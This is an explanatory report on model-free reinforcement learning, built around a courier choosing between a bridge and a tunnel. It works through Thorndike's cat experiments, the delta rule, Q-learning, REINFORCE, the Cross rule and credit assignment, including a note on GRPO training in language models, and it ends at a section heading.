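# Model-free reinforcement learning and heuristics that work before they are understood

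## What it is to follow a heuristic without knowing why it works

In reinforcement learning, an agent, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, learns how to behave from signals of how well things have gone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to psychologists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who found that animals could learn quite complex behaviour from rewards and punishments alone, with no instructions or examples to copy. Engineers later built algorithms that learn in a similar way. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent can come to act well by repeating actions that were followed by reward, without ever working out how its surroundings produce the reward.

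A courier has to drive across a river by nine every morning. He can take the bridge or the tunnel, and in his first weeks he has no preference. The bridge gets him there on time more often, and each on-time arrival makes him slightly more likely to take the same route the next day. By the end of the year he takes the bridge nine mornings in ten, though he has kept no log of arrival times and nobody has told him anything about the traffic.

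The courier's situation is the depot gate in the morning with a full van, and his action is the turn he makes there. The reward is the number or event that follows an action and drives learning, in his case arriving on time. By this definition, an agent need not want the reward, and the courier may care far more about the view from the bridge. His policy is the mapping he follows from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. At the gate, he takes the bridge with probability 0.9 and the tunnel with probability 0.1. "Take the bridge" is a heuristic, a rule of action that tends to succeed in the situations where the agent learned it, whether or not the agent knows why. The rule doesn't specify those situations, so if the courier moves to the evening shift, when the traffic runs the other way, he will probably still take the bridge.

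### Disposition, belief and explanation

The courier certainly has a disposition to turn towards the bridge when he is at the gate. He may also believe that the bridge gets him there on time more often than the tunnel does. And he may have an explanation, for instance that a ferry lands at half past seven and its lorries fill the tunnel until nine.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. A dispatcher with a spreadsheet of arrival times can believe that the bridge is better and have no idea why. The courier, if asked, may say the two routes are much the same and go on taking the bridge. The explanation becomes useful on a morning when the ferry does not sail, because a driver who knows about the lorries will try the tunnel that day, while a driver who knows only the averages has no reason to. The rest of this report is about how an agent can have the disposition without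 the belief or the explanation, and how well it can do with the disposition alone.

An agent can also succeed through a disposition while being wrong about why it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* retells a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on the cigarette pack without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. She reliably succeeds in annoying Joe, but if asked how, she would confidently say it was the smoking.

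Some philosophers would reject the distinction between disposition and belief. To catch a ball, players shift their gaze ahead of it one or more times during its flight, but they believe they are tracking it the whole way. If believing something requires acknowledging it, the players have no true belief about their own method. A less demanding account, associated with Robert Stalnaker, holds that people believe something if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want, whatever that happens to be, if it were true. Defenders of this account say that a player who regularly catches the ball by some method thereby believes that the method is a way to catch it. By the same reasoning, the courier believes in the bridge simply because he takes it.

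That conclusion doesn't follow, because the account requires the courier's actions to suit whatever he happens to want. Suppose the courier wants to arrive late one day to dodge a meeting. He should take the tunnel if he believes that the bridge is the punctual route, but if he only has a tendency to turn towards the bridge, he will take it and arrive on time. So even the undemanding account of belief requires more than a disposition to take one route. A workable test is whether the courier can use the information in other ways, such as advising a colleague, placing a bet or arriving late on purpose.

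The courier's silence about the bridge would not settle whether he believes in it. Gilbert Ryle, who made the distinction between knowing how and knowing that famous in 1949, argued that intelligent action cannot always require first thinking about a proposition, since that thinking would itself have to be intelligent and so require earlier thinking, without end. Carl Ginet replied that people act on beliefs without thinking about them. In his example, someone leaving a room turns the knob automatically but still knows that turning it opens the door. The courier may likewise believe in the bridge without thinking about it. A poor explanation would not count against him either, because being able to do something is different from being able to explain how one does it.

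There is medical evidence that practice can improve the performance of someone who does not remember practising. The patient HM lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain to relieve his epilepsy. He still got better, over ten trials, at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. Critics who reread the original report point out that someone had to tell HM what the task was at the start of each trial, so his skill did depend on some factual knowledge. But that knowledge is like the courier's knowledge that he has parcels to deliver, and it included no memory of the practice that had made HM better at tracing.

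### The expected-utility agent

Economists and decision theorists start from a very different figure. An expected-utility agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by its beliefs about outcomes. Say the bridge gets the courier there on time on 80% of days and the tunnel on 50%, and give punctual arrival a utility of 1 and late arrival a utility of 0. Then

- bridge: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
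- tunnel: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and the agent takes the bridge. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives, an option with possible consequences x₁, x₂ and so on, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, has the value V = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where u is the utility of each consequence.

The sum is easy to compute, but its inputs are harder to obtain. Someone has to list every possible outcome without overlaps, then assign each one a utility and a probability under each action. If the van can also get a parking fine on the far bank, a list containing only "on time" and "late" is inadequate. The idealised version of this agent, the "economic man" of the textbooks, has complete information about his options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can solve whatever optimisation problem results.

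The drifting courier has none of these ingredients, yet he takes the same route as the agent who has all of them. He has never separated how likely an outcome is from how good it is. A route that gives a reward of 1 on 80% of days and a route that gives 2 on 40% of days both average 0.8, so an agent that responds only to average reward will treat them alike. The expected-utility agent also values them equally, but it stores probability and value separately and can change one without the other. When the radio reports a closed lane, it lowers its estimate for the bridge from 80% to 30%, recalculates, and takes the tunnel that morning. An agent that only drifts has to be late several times before it switches. Real couriers listen to the radio, and most people combine the two approaches. It is disputed whether one can still describe the pure drifter as maximising expected utility on the ground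 that he chooses as if he had done the calculation.

A world model is a representation that an agent can use to predict what follows each action in each situation. Model-based choice means using a world model to predict the results of actions, and choosing between the actions by valuing those results. Model-free learning means changing behaviour directly from experienced reward, without learning or consulting a world model. Some model-free learners store a cached value for each action, which is an estimate of how much reward follows, with no record of which outcomes produced it.

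The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates model-based choice with two restaurants. One is a $2 bus ride away, costs $30 and rates eight out of ten for taste. The other is next door, costs $50 and rates ten. A diner with those facts can compare the two without having eaten at either. Cached values would not allow this, since there are none until the first meal. A world model need not contain an explanation, though. "The bridge is on time 80% of days" is already a small piece of a world model and is good enough for prediction, though it includes nothing about ferries and lorries.

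### Thorndike's cats

Experiments on hungry cats provided early evidence that reward can shape behaviour without relying on the animal's understanding. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike began his studies at twenty-three, published the original monograph in June 1898, and collected the work in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). He objected to the use of anecdotes as evidence. He complained that dogs get lost hundreds of times and no one notices, but when one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story spreads at once. His main target was George Romanes, who had collected reports of cats opening latched doors and concluded that the cats had "a very definite idea as to the mechanical properties of a door".

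Thorndike shut a hungry cat in a slatted box about twenty inches long, with food outside in plain view. The cat could open the door with a simple act, such as clawing down a loop of wire, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever. He timed how long the cat took to get out, fed it, put it back, and repeated this until the time was short and steady. If the cat failed for long enough, he took it out without feeding it.

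Most of the cats began by frantically clawing, biting and squeezing at everything for minutes, until a paw caught the loop. Cat 12 had 24 trials in the box with a loop at the front. It took 160 seconds to get out on the first trial, 30 on the second and 90 on the third. The rise on the third trial suggests that the cat had not had a flash of insight on the second. From the sixteenth trial onwards it never took more than 10 seconds, and its average fell from 71 seconds over the first five trials to a little over 7 over the last five. According to Thorndike, the useless impulses were gradually "stamped out" and the successful one was "stamped in" by the pleasure that followed it.

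One of Thorndike's boxes had no mechanism for a cat to understand. He let the cat out when it licked itself or, for some cats, when it scratched itself. The cats learned this too, and soon began to lick or scratch shortly after he put them in. Over time, the lick shrank to a turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and the scratch to a brief wave of the paw. Thorndike said he did not know why the movements shrank. This is a very clear case of a rule that works for a reason its user cannot discover, since licking or scratching worked because Thorndike had decided to reward it.

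After six or eight boxes, a cat was more likely to claw at loose objects and less likely to try squeezing through holes, and it learned to escape new boxes of the same general sort faster. "Claw at whatever is loose" is a heuristic that applies across these boxes, and a cat can follow it without understanding how the doors work.

Thorndike denied that the cats reasoned, mainly because their escape times fell slowly, which he took to show "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain". An animal that saw how the box worked ought to do the right thing at once from then on, so its times would drop suddenly and stay low. He allowed that a very simple act might produce a sudden drop without any inference, but he found no such drop in scores of records from the harder boxes.

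Thorndike drew a second argument from the box with a thumb latch, where the cat had to press the latch and push the door together. Five of the eight cats escaped at least once, but only three mastered it. Cat 1 got out in 50 seconds on its fourth trial but failed for an hour on its last. Cat 6 escaped eleven times but failed its last three trials. Thorndike argued that if the cats had once inferred what to do, they could hardly have failed to infer it again.

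In tests of imitation, cats, dogs and chicks that had not found the way out on their own almost never learned it from watching another animal. One dog certainly saw a companion escape 66 times, and probably another 93, then spent forty minutes in the same box without getting out. Taking a cat's paw and pressing the latch down with it did not help either.

The gradual slope of the learning curve is the weakest part of this argument, because a cat that did form beliefs could also improve gradually. A cat makes many movements in 160 seconds of struggling, and even a careful reasoner would need several more escapes to find out which of them had opened the door. Some boxes also gave the cat little to reason from; in one, the string ran outside, where the cat could not see it. The cats that escaped repeatedly and then lost the ability are much harder to reconcile with reasoning. The experiments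 are strong evidence that an animal can learn to open a latched door without understanding latches, which was enough to refute Romanes's inference, but they are weaker evidence that cats never reason. Thorndike claimed at first to describe "just these particular animals", though he expected other mammals, except primates, to be much the same.

Thorndike drew the law of effect from these results. In its 1911 form, the law states that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it returns. Discomfort weakens the connection and makes the response less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to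 reach or keep. Such a state need not be good for the animal, and he named overeating and alcohol among the most potent satisfiers for humans.

The law connects a response to a situation. Food strengthens that connection but is not part of it, so as far as the law goes, a cat in front of the loop has an urge to claw but no expectation of fish. The law also requires only that satisfaction accompany the act or soon follow it, not that the act cause it. An act that preceded a meal by luck would therefore be strengthened in the same way as one that produced the meal.

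The law of effect has lasted as a description of one way to learn, and the courier at his depot gate learns this way. Thorndike went too far in thinking that this law and a law of exercise, by which repetition also strengthens a connection, accounted for all learning, including human reasoning. By 1948 Edward Tolman was arguing from experiments on rats in mazes that the animals built something like maps and used them to learn new routes to a reward more quickly. Thorndike also wrote that more satisfaction meant more strengthening, but he gave no rule for how much.

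## How reward changes behaviour without a model of the world

In the twentieth century, psychologists, economists and computer scientists developed update rules that specify how much each reward changes behaviour, which Thorndike's law had not done. Each rule uses an action and the reward that followed it to adjust one or more stored numbers, which the agent then uses to make its next choice. These numbers can be estimates of how much reward each action brings, the agent's tendencies to take each action, or both.

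The courier example works for all of them. He gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. As before, he arrives on time on 80% of the days he takes the bridge and 50% of the days he takes the tunnel.

### Cached values

The delta rule keeps a cached value Q for each action. After the agent takes an action and receives a reward r, the value of that action changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

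The arrow means "becomes". The bracket is the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the courier starts with a value of 0 for the bridge and a step size of 0.1, and his first three bridge trips are on time, on time and late:

- on time: 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1
- on time: 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19
- late: 0.19 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.19) = 0.171

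The second success adds less than the first because the courier already partly expected it. Once the value reaches 0.8, a punctual trip adds 0.02 and a late one subtracts 0.08. On a route that is punctual four times in five, these changes cancel out on average, so the value stays near 0.8 without the courier having to count anything.

The value is a weighted average of past rewards. The latest reward has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. If the late trip had come first, the same three outcomes would have left a value of 0.19.

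With a step size of 0.1, the value never settles and typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.09. A step size of 1/n on the nth trip would make the value the average of all trips, which does settle, but the courier would then be slow to notice a change. If a closed lane cuts the bridge's punctuality from 80% to 30%, a courier with a step size of 0.1 needs about nine bridge trips before the bridge's value falls below the tunnel's 0.5. A courier who uses the average and has already made 200 bridge trips needs about 300 more.

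The learner still has to use these values to choose an action, and always taking the one with the highest value is a bad method. Suppose both routes start at 0 and the courier happens to try the tunnel first and arrives on time. The tunnel's value is now 0.1. Late trips can shrink that value but never reduce it to 0, so he will always take the tunnel and never try the bridge.

Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two common remedies. An agent can take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Or it can use the softmax rule, which gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher values:

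P(bridge) = e^(Q_bridge/τ) / (e^(Q_bridge/τ) + e^(Q_tunnel/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. If the bridge has a value of 0.8 and the other route 0.5, the courier takes the bridge on 57% of mornings at a temperature of 1, 90% at about 0.14, and 95% at 0.1.

### Q-learning

The delta rule has nothing to work with when an action earns no reward itself and only leads somewhere useful. Suppose the courier, after crossing the bridge, reaches a junction where he can take the ring road or the high street, and the reward comes only at the customer's door. No reward follows directly from the turn he made at the depot gate. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, deals with this by counting the value of the next situation as part of the reward:

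Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" term is the highest cached value among the actions b available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the ring road already has a value of 0.5 at the junction and γ is 0.9, one unrewarded crossing raises the value of the bridge at the gate from 0 to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

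The agent stores one number for every pair of situation and action. After each action, it uses the situation that follows once, to update that number, and then discards it. So the courier has no record that the bridge leads to the junction. If the ring road closes and he learns at the junction that taking it is now useless, the value of choosing the bridge at the gate stays the same until he drives over the bridge again.

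Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values nevertheless become correct. "Correct" means that each number equals the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally from then on. An agent with those numbers can act optimally just by taking the highest one in each situation. The theorem guarantees this in the limit, with probability 1, under these conditions:

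- The world has finitely many situations and actions, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and action.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often.
- For each pair of situation and action, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent keeps a separate entry in a table for each pair.

The step sizes must add up to infinity so that experience can overcome any starting guess, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the effect of luck dies away. Steps that shrink like 1/n meet both conditions, but a constant 0.1 fails the second. Endless trials are a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan pointed out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random world without them, because an action that the agent has tried only a few times may have been unlucky. The guarantee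 also depends on the table, since Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when the agent represents its values in some other way, as a neural network does. Even with a table, convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that the courier's values will be accurate at the end of his first year.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the situation, action, reward and next situation from one step of the agent's experience. The cards lie in a stack with the newest on top and the starting guesses at the bottom. To take an action in the game, the player searches down from the top for a card with the current situation and that action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next situation, with only the cards below still in play. On tails, the player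 throws the card away and searches further down. A player who reaches the bottom collects the starting guess and stops.

For the courier's three bridge trips, the player has a 10% chance of replaying the late trip, a 9% chance of replaying the second punctual one and an 8.1% chance of replaying the first. The expected winnings are 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.171, which equals the cached value. Watkins and Dayan showed that the values a Q-learner has stored are always the best achievable scores in the card game built from its history. As the stack grows, the game comes to match the real world, and the stored values approach the correct ones.

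The stack of cards is a kind of world model, because it records what followed each action. But it exists only in the proof, and the Q-learner keeps only the scores. Watkins and Dayan also noted that the line between agents with and without a model is not sharp. If an agent remembered its experiences and repeated the same update on them endlessly, it would arrive at the values that a planner would calculate from a model fitted to those experiences.

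### Policy gradient

An agent can also skip values and adjust its policy directly. One motive for this was the difficulty of working with values that are approximated rather than stored in a table. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues wrote that approximating values and deriving a policy from them had so far proved theoretically intractable. They explored giving the policy its own adjustable parameters instead.

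A policy gradient method makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. It is designed to move the parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The derivation shows why this doesn't require a world model, even though the average reward depends on how the world responds to each action.

Take one whole trip, a sequence of situations and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with total reward R. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and T(s′|s, a) for the probability that the world then produces situation s′. The probability of the trip is a product:

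P(trip) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The average reward J is the sum, over all possible trips, of P(trip) × R(trip). Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient of J, written ∇J, is

∇J = Σ ∇P(trip) × R(trip)

An agent can't use this as it stands, because it would have to go through every possible trip. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log P = ∇P / P, so ∇P can be replaced by P × ∇log P:

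∇J = Σ P(trip) × ∇log P(trip) × R(trip)

This is now an average over trips, weighted by how often they happen, and an agent can estimate an average by making some trips. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

log P(trip) = log P(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

At this step the world's transition probabilities drop out. Changing the courier's policy does not change how the river traffic responds to a given turn, so the T terms do not contain θ and their gradient is zero. The same goes for the starting situation. What remains is

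∇J = average of [R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

and the update after each trip is θ ← θ + α × R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ). The agent needs the reward, which it receives, and the gradient of its own policy, which it can calculate. The transition probabilities still matter a great deal, because they determine which trips end well. They enter the update through the trips the agent actually makes, and the agent never has to know or estimate them.

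This update is the REINFORCE algorithm. Williams (1992) developed it in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* for neural networks whose units produce random outputs. He proved that if every parameter has the same step size, the average update equals the step size times the true gradient. He stressed that the algorithm doesn't explicitly estimate the gradient or store information from which one could compute an estimate. This is why he put "simple" in the title, though he thought "non-model-based" might be more informative.

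For the courier, a single number h is enough. He takes the bridge with probability p = s(h), where s is the logistic function, s(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). At h = 0 he takes either route with probability 0.5, and a larger h favours the bridge. The gradient of log π with respect to h works out as 1 − p if he took the bridge and −p if he took the tunnel. So the update is

- after a bridge trip: h ← h + αr(1 − p)
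- after a tunnel trip: h ← h − αrp

If h starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5, one rewarded bridge trip raises h to 0 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the probability of choosing the bridge from 0.5 to 0.56. A second raises h to 0.47 and the probability to 0.62. A late trip on either route changes nothing because the update is multiplied by the reward, which is 0. The bridge becomes the more likely choice only because its trips bring more rewarded mornings than the tunnel's do.

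A rule that responds only to success works poorly when every outcome brings some reward. If a punctual trip paid 11 and a late one 10, each trip would push the courier strongly towards repeating what he had just done, and the difference between the routes would emerge only slowly from the noise. The usual solution is to replace r with r − b, where b is a baseline. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action just taken, because the pushes of 1 − p and −p, weighted by how often each occurs, cancel out: p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. A common baseline is a running average of recent reward, and developers of language models often use the average score of a group of answers to the same question.

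Williams's theorem holds for any such baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another, but he reported that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning in practice. In Richard Sutton's 1984 comparison, a version of REINFORCE with a running-average baseline did better than every other algorithm he tested. This baseline needs a tiny amount of extra memory, because the courier now stores a prediction of how mornings generally turn out as well as his tendency to take the bridge.

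### The Bush–Mosteller and Cross rule

An older rule does without even the number h and changes the probability itself. It goes back to the psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the early 1950s, and John Cross published a version for economic behaviour in 1973. When the agent takes an action that had probability p and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, that probability changes:

p ← p + cr(1 − p)

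Here c is the step size. The probability of every other action shrinks by the fraction cr, so the total stays at 1. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* describes the result as a weighted average of the old probabilities and a policy that always takes the chosen action. With c = 0.1, a courier's probability of taking the bridge rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after one punctual bridge trip and to 0.595 after two. Late trips leave the probabilities unchanged, as with REINFORCE without a baseline.

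To find the expected change on a given morning, write m_B and m_T for the mean rewards of the bridge and the tunnel. With probability p the courier takes the bridge, and p rises by c × m_B × (1 − p) on average. With probability 1 − p he takes the tunnel, and p falls by c × m_T × p on average. Together:

expected change in p = p × c × m_B(1 − p) − (1 − p) × c × m_T × p = cp(1 − p)(m_B − m_T)

So the courier drifts towards the better route at a speed proportional to how much better it is, although he has not stored the mean reward of either. At p = 0.5, the drift is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.0075 a morning. The drift is slow when p is near 0 or 1, because he rarely tries one of the routes and so has little to compare.

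Williams showed that a two-action rule of this kind is a special case of REINFORCE in which the adjustable parameter is the probability itself and the step size shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1. When the courier adjusts h instead, the expected change in his probability is roughly proportional to p²(1 − p)² rather than p(1 − p). *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) derives the same squared factor for REINFORCE learners that choose between cooperating and defecting, along with a term for the randomness of the updates.

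On the smooth average path, a courier using the Cross rule with c = 0.1 takes about 73 mornings to go from a 50% chance of choosing the bridge to 90%, and one using REINFORCE with a step size of 0.5 takes about 89. Going from 50% to 99% takes the Cross courier about 153 mornings and the REINFORCE courier about 720. Both improve the whole time, but after a year the Cross courier almost always takes the bridge, while the REINFORCE courier still takes the tunnel now and then.

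The two-action rule drifts towards the better action on average, but Williams noted that it eventually settles on one action for good and always has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two traps, which sometimes ends in the left-hand trap even if the walk leans to the right. The chance of settling on the worse action depends on the step size. With c = 1, Cross's original form, the first punctual trip raises the probability of that route to 1. A courier who starts at 50% would then lock on to the tunnel with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.40), or about 38%. With c = 0.1 the chance falls to roughly 1%.

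The formula for the drift is also well known in biology from the replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection. In this model, the share xᵢ of a type in a population changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), where fᵢ is the type's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness, so a type spreads if it does better than average. If there are two types, p is the share of the "bridge" type, and fitness is mean reward, then p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(m_B − m_T), which is the Cross rule's drift without the step size.

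In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved a formal version of this resemblance for players who learn in this way while playing against each other. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result in terms of the step size. As the step size goes to zero and time is rescaled to match, the learning process follows the replicator dynamics over any fixed finite period. The restriction to a finite period matters because a learner with a fixed step size and unlimited time can still get stuck on the wrong action. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners in three simple games with a step size of 0.001 and found that their paths lay precisely on the curves predicted by the replicator equation.

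Natural selection produces well-adapted animals without foresight, and the theorem makes precise how a single agent's habits can improve in the same way. Learning of this kind also shares a weakness with selection, because favouring whatever currently does better than average may never settle on a stable outcome. When two learners face each other, the best action keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, Garrido-Merchán followed the replicator dynamics from probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The probabilities circled the even mixture without approaching it, but the average payoff stayed at zero throughout, so someone who looked only at the payoff would think that learning had finished.

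A related result covers agents that store values. It applies to a softmax agent with a constant temperature that uses a variant of Q-learning which compensates for how rarely it tries some actions. The smooth limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes the probabilities back towards an even mixture. A courier who stores values can therefore drift towards the bridge in much the same way as one who stores only probabilities, so watching a courier drive is a poor way to tell which kind he is.

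### Actor-critic

In an actor-critic agent, the critic stores a value V for each situation, which is the reward the agent can expect from there under its current policy, and updates it by the delta rule. The actor stores the policy and changes it in proportion to the critic's prediction error. This is in effect REINFORCE with a learned baseline. When reward is delayed, the error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), so reaching a situation with a higher value can produce a positive error before any reward arrives. Dopamine neurons seem to signal an error like this.

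Suppose the critic's value at the depot gate is 0.6 and the actor has h = 0, with step sizes of 0.1 for the critic and 0.5 for the actor. If the courier takes the bridge and arrives on time, the error is 0.4. The critic's value then rises to 0.64, h to 0.1, and the probability of taking the bridge to 0.525. If he arrives late, the error is −0.6, and the critic's value falls to 0.54, h to −0.15, and the probability to 0.46. Plain REINFORCE would have left h unchanged after the late trip.

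Researchers were already using actor-critic designs by 1983. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed a class of them in which the actor and critic learn at different speeds. The critic estimates values, and the actor uses those estimates to move in an approximate gradient direction. These designs are still model-free because neither part represents what follows an action, so the critic can signal that a result was better than expected but not why.

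### Which stored numbers amount to a belief

The courier's cached value for the bridge is the best candidate for a belief that the bridge works. It is a prediction about a particular action, it can be wrong, and he can correct it after each trip. If arriving on time earns 1 and arriving late earns 0, a value of 0.8 also predicts an 80% chance of arriving on time. If he could also use the value to place a bet or to arrive late on purpose, it would pass the earlier test for a belief. But a bare Q-learner uses these values only to choose actions, so whether they serve as beliefs depends on what else the agent can do with them.

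Even then, he would be predicting reward rather than punctuality. If he came to enjoy the view from the bridge and the enjoyment acted as a reward, the bridge's value would rise even though he was late as often as before, and his bets would start to lose money. He also could not tell from the value why it was high or low, so it would not help him on a morning when the ferry did not sail.

A bare policy is a much weaker candidate, because a 90% tendency to take the bridge doesn't forecast anything, so no arrival time could show it to be wrong. It also doesn't measure how much better the bridge is. With the Cross rule, the courier reaches 90% after about 73 mornings if the bridge is better by 0.3, and after about 37 if it is better by 0.6, so the same percentage can reflect a large advantage or long practice. If the two routes were equally good, chance alone would eventually commit him to one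 of them, whereas his cached values would keep hovering around the same figure. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) notes that the model Börgers and Sarin studied has no separate score for each action, only the probabilities.

A learner of this kind usually drifts towards the better action, so an observer who knows how the courier learns can treat the probability as evidence about the bridge. The courier cannot draw that inference from the policy alone.

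The actor-critic courier falls in between. If he takes the bridge on 90% of mornings, his critic's value at the gate settles near 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. He could use that value to estimate his chance of being on time tomorrow. But it is the same whichever route he is about to take, so it would not help him advise a colleague on which one to choose.

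## How credit reaches the action that earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions deserve the credit for a reward. A model-free learner has to do this without knowing how any of them could have produced the reward. Before the courier arrives on time, he takes dozens of actions, such as loading the van, tapping the dashboard, turning towards the bridge and retuning the radio. If he knew that lorries from the ferry fill the tunnel, he would know that the turn mattered and the radio didn't. Without an explanation, he has little more than the order of events to go on.

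### Delay

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps after an action adds only 0.35 times as much to that action's value as an immediate reward would. Q-learning passes this value back slowly because each update moves it only one step. Suppose all the courier's values start at zero and the reward comes at the end of a ten-step trip. The first success changes only the value of the last step, and the second can change the value of the step before it. The value of the first step, the turn at the depot gate, can't change until the tenth success at the earliest.

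An eligibility trace speeds this up. The agent keeps a second number for each pair of situation and action, sets it to 1 when it takes the action, and multiplies it by a trace factor at every later step. When a prediction error occurs, every value changes by the step size times the error times its trace. The trace factor is usually the discount factor times a separate decay rate, for instance 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With a step size of 0.1 and a prediction error of 1, the last three actions gain

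- last action: 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1
- one step earlier: 0.1 × 1 × 0.72 = 0.072
- two steps earlier: 0.1 × 1 × 0.72² ≈ 0.052

So if the courier takes the bridge, then retunes the radio, then folds in his mirror and arrives on time, folding in the mirror gets the most credit and taking the bridge the least. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, object that such methods use time as their only measure of relevance. They call recency a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but say an agent could learn a better one.

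Repetition corrects much of the error, so credit that is wrong on almost every trip is roughly right on average. On mornings when the courier leaves the mirror alone, that choice also gains 0.1, so the values of the two mirror options rise together. The bridge's value rises above the tunnel's because more of the mornings on the bridge end well.

### Useless gestures

Assigning credit correctly on average isn't always enough. Suppose the courier sometimes taps the dashboard before he pulls out. The tap doesn't affect the traffic, so his average reward is the same whether or not he taps, and under the Cross rule the expected change in the probability of tapping is zero.

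The probability does change each morning, though. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1 every day, if the courier's probability of tapping is 0.5 and he taps, it rises to 0.55. If he doesn't tap, it falls to 0.45, because the reward then strengthens not tapping. From 0.7, it rises to 0.73 on seven mornings in ten and falls to 0.63 on the other three, so the average is still 0.7.

Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale, which means that the expected next value always equals the present one. A martingale that can't leave the range from 0 to 1 must settle down, with probability 1. This one can settle only at 0 or 1, where the courier always does the same thing, because at any value in between, each morning still shifts it. At 0.7, for example, it moves by 0.03 or 0.07. Since the average over many couriers stays the same, half of those who start at 0.5 end up always tapping and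 the other half end up never tapping. Of those who start at 0.1, one in ten ends up always tapping. A courier with twenty idle gestures that each start at 0.1 will, on average, get stuck with two of them.

The step size c determines how long this takes. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how undecided the courier is, and each reward of 1 shrinks its expected value by the fraction c². This value halves about every 69 mornings with a step size of 0.1, and about every 6,900 with 0.01. Learning to prefer the bridge becomes only ten times slower with the smaller step, so a learner with a small step size acquires the useful habit long before the useless one. In the small-step limit that Börgers and Sarin studied, the probability of the tap would stay at its starting value over any finite period.

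A REINFORCE courier's expected update is also zero, but the update applies to the number h, which has no upper or lower limit. His probability of tapping therefore never locks at 0 or 1, although it can stay close to either for very long stretches.

Something similar happens when developers train a language model on questions with several equally correct answers. GRPO, a policy gradient method that uses a group's average score as its baseline, gives all correct answers in the group the same credit. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, calculate that on average GRPO doesn't favour one correct answer over another. Their relative probabilities therefore change at random through sampling, as the frequencies of neutral genes do in a small population. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation that started with three equally likely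 correct answers. Over 300 training steps, GRPO collapsed onto one of them, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high.

Pure drift may not be the only cause of that collapse. According to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), when a wrong answer still has some probability (less than half), REINFORCE and GRPO push harder towards whichever correct answer is already more common, because the model produces that answer more often and so reinforces it more often. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's calculation lacks this effect because it models the probabilities as changing smoothly and directly, while a real model adjusts the scores that determine them.

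### Skinner's pigeons

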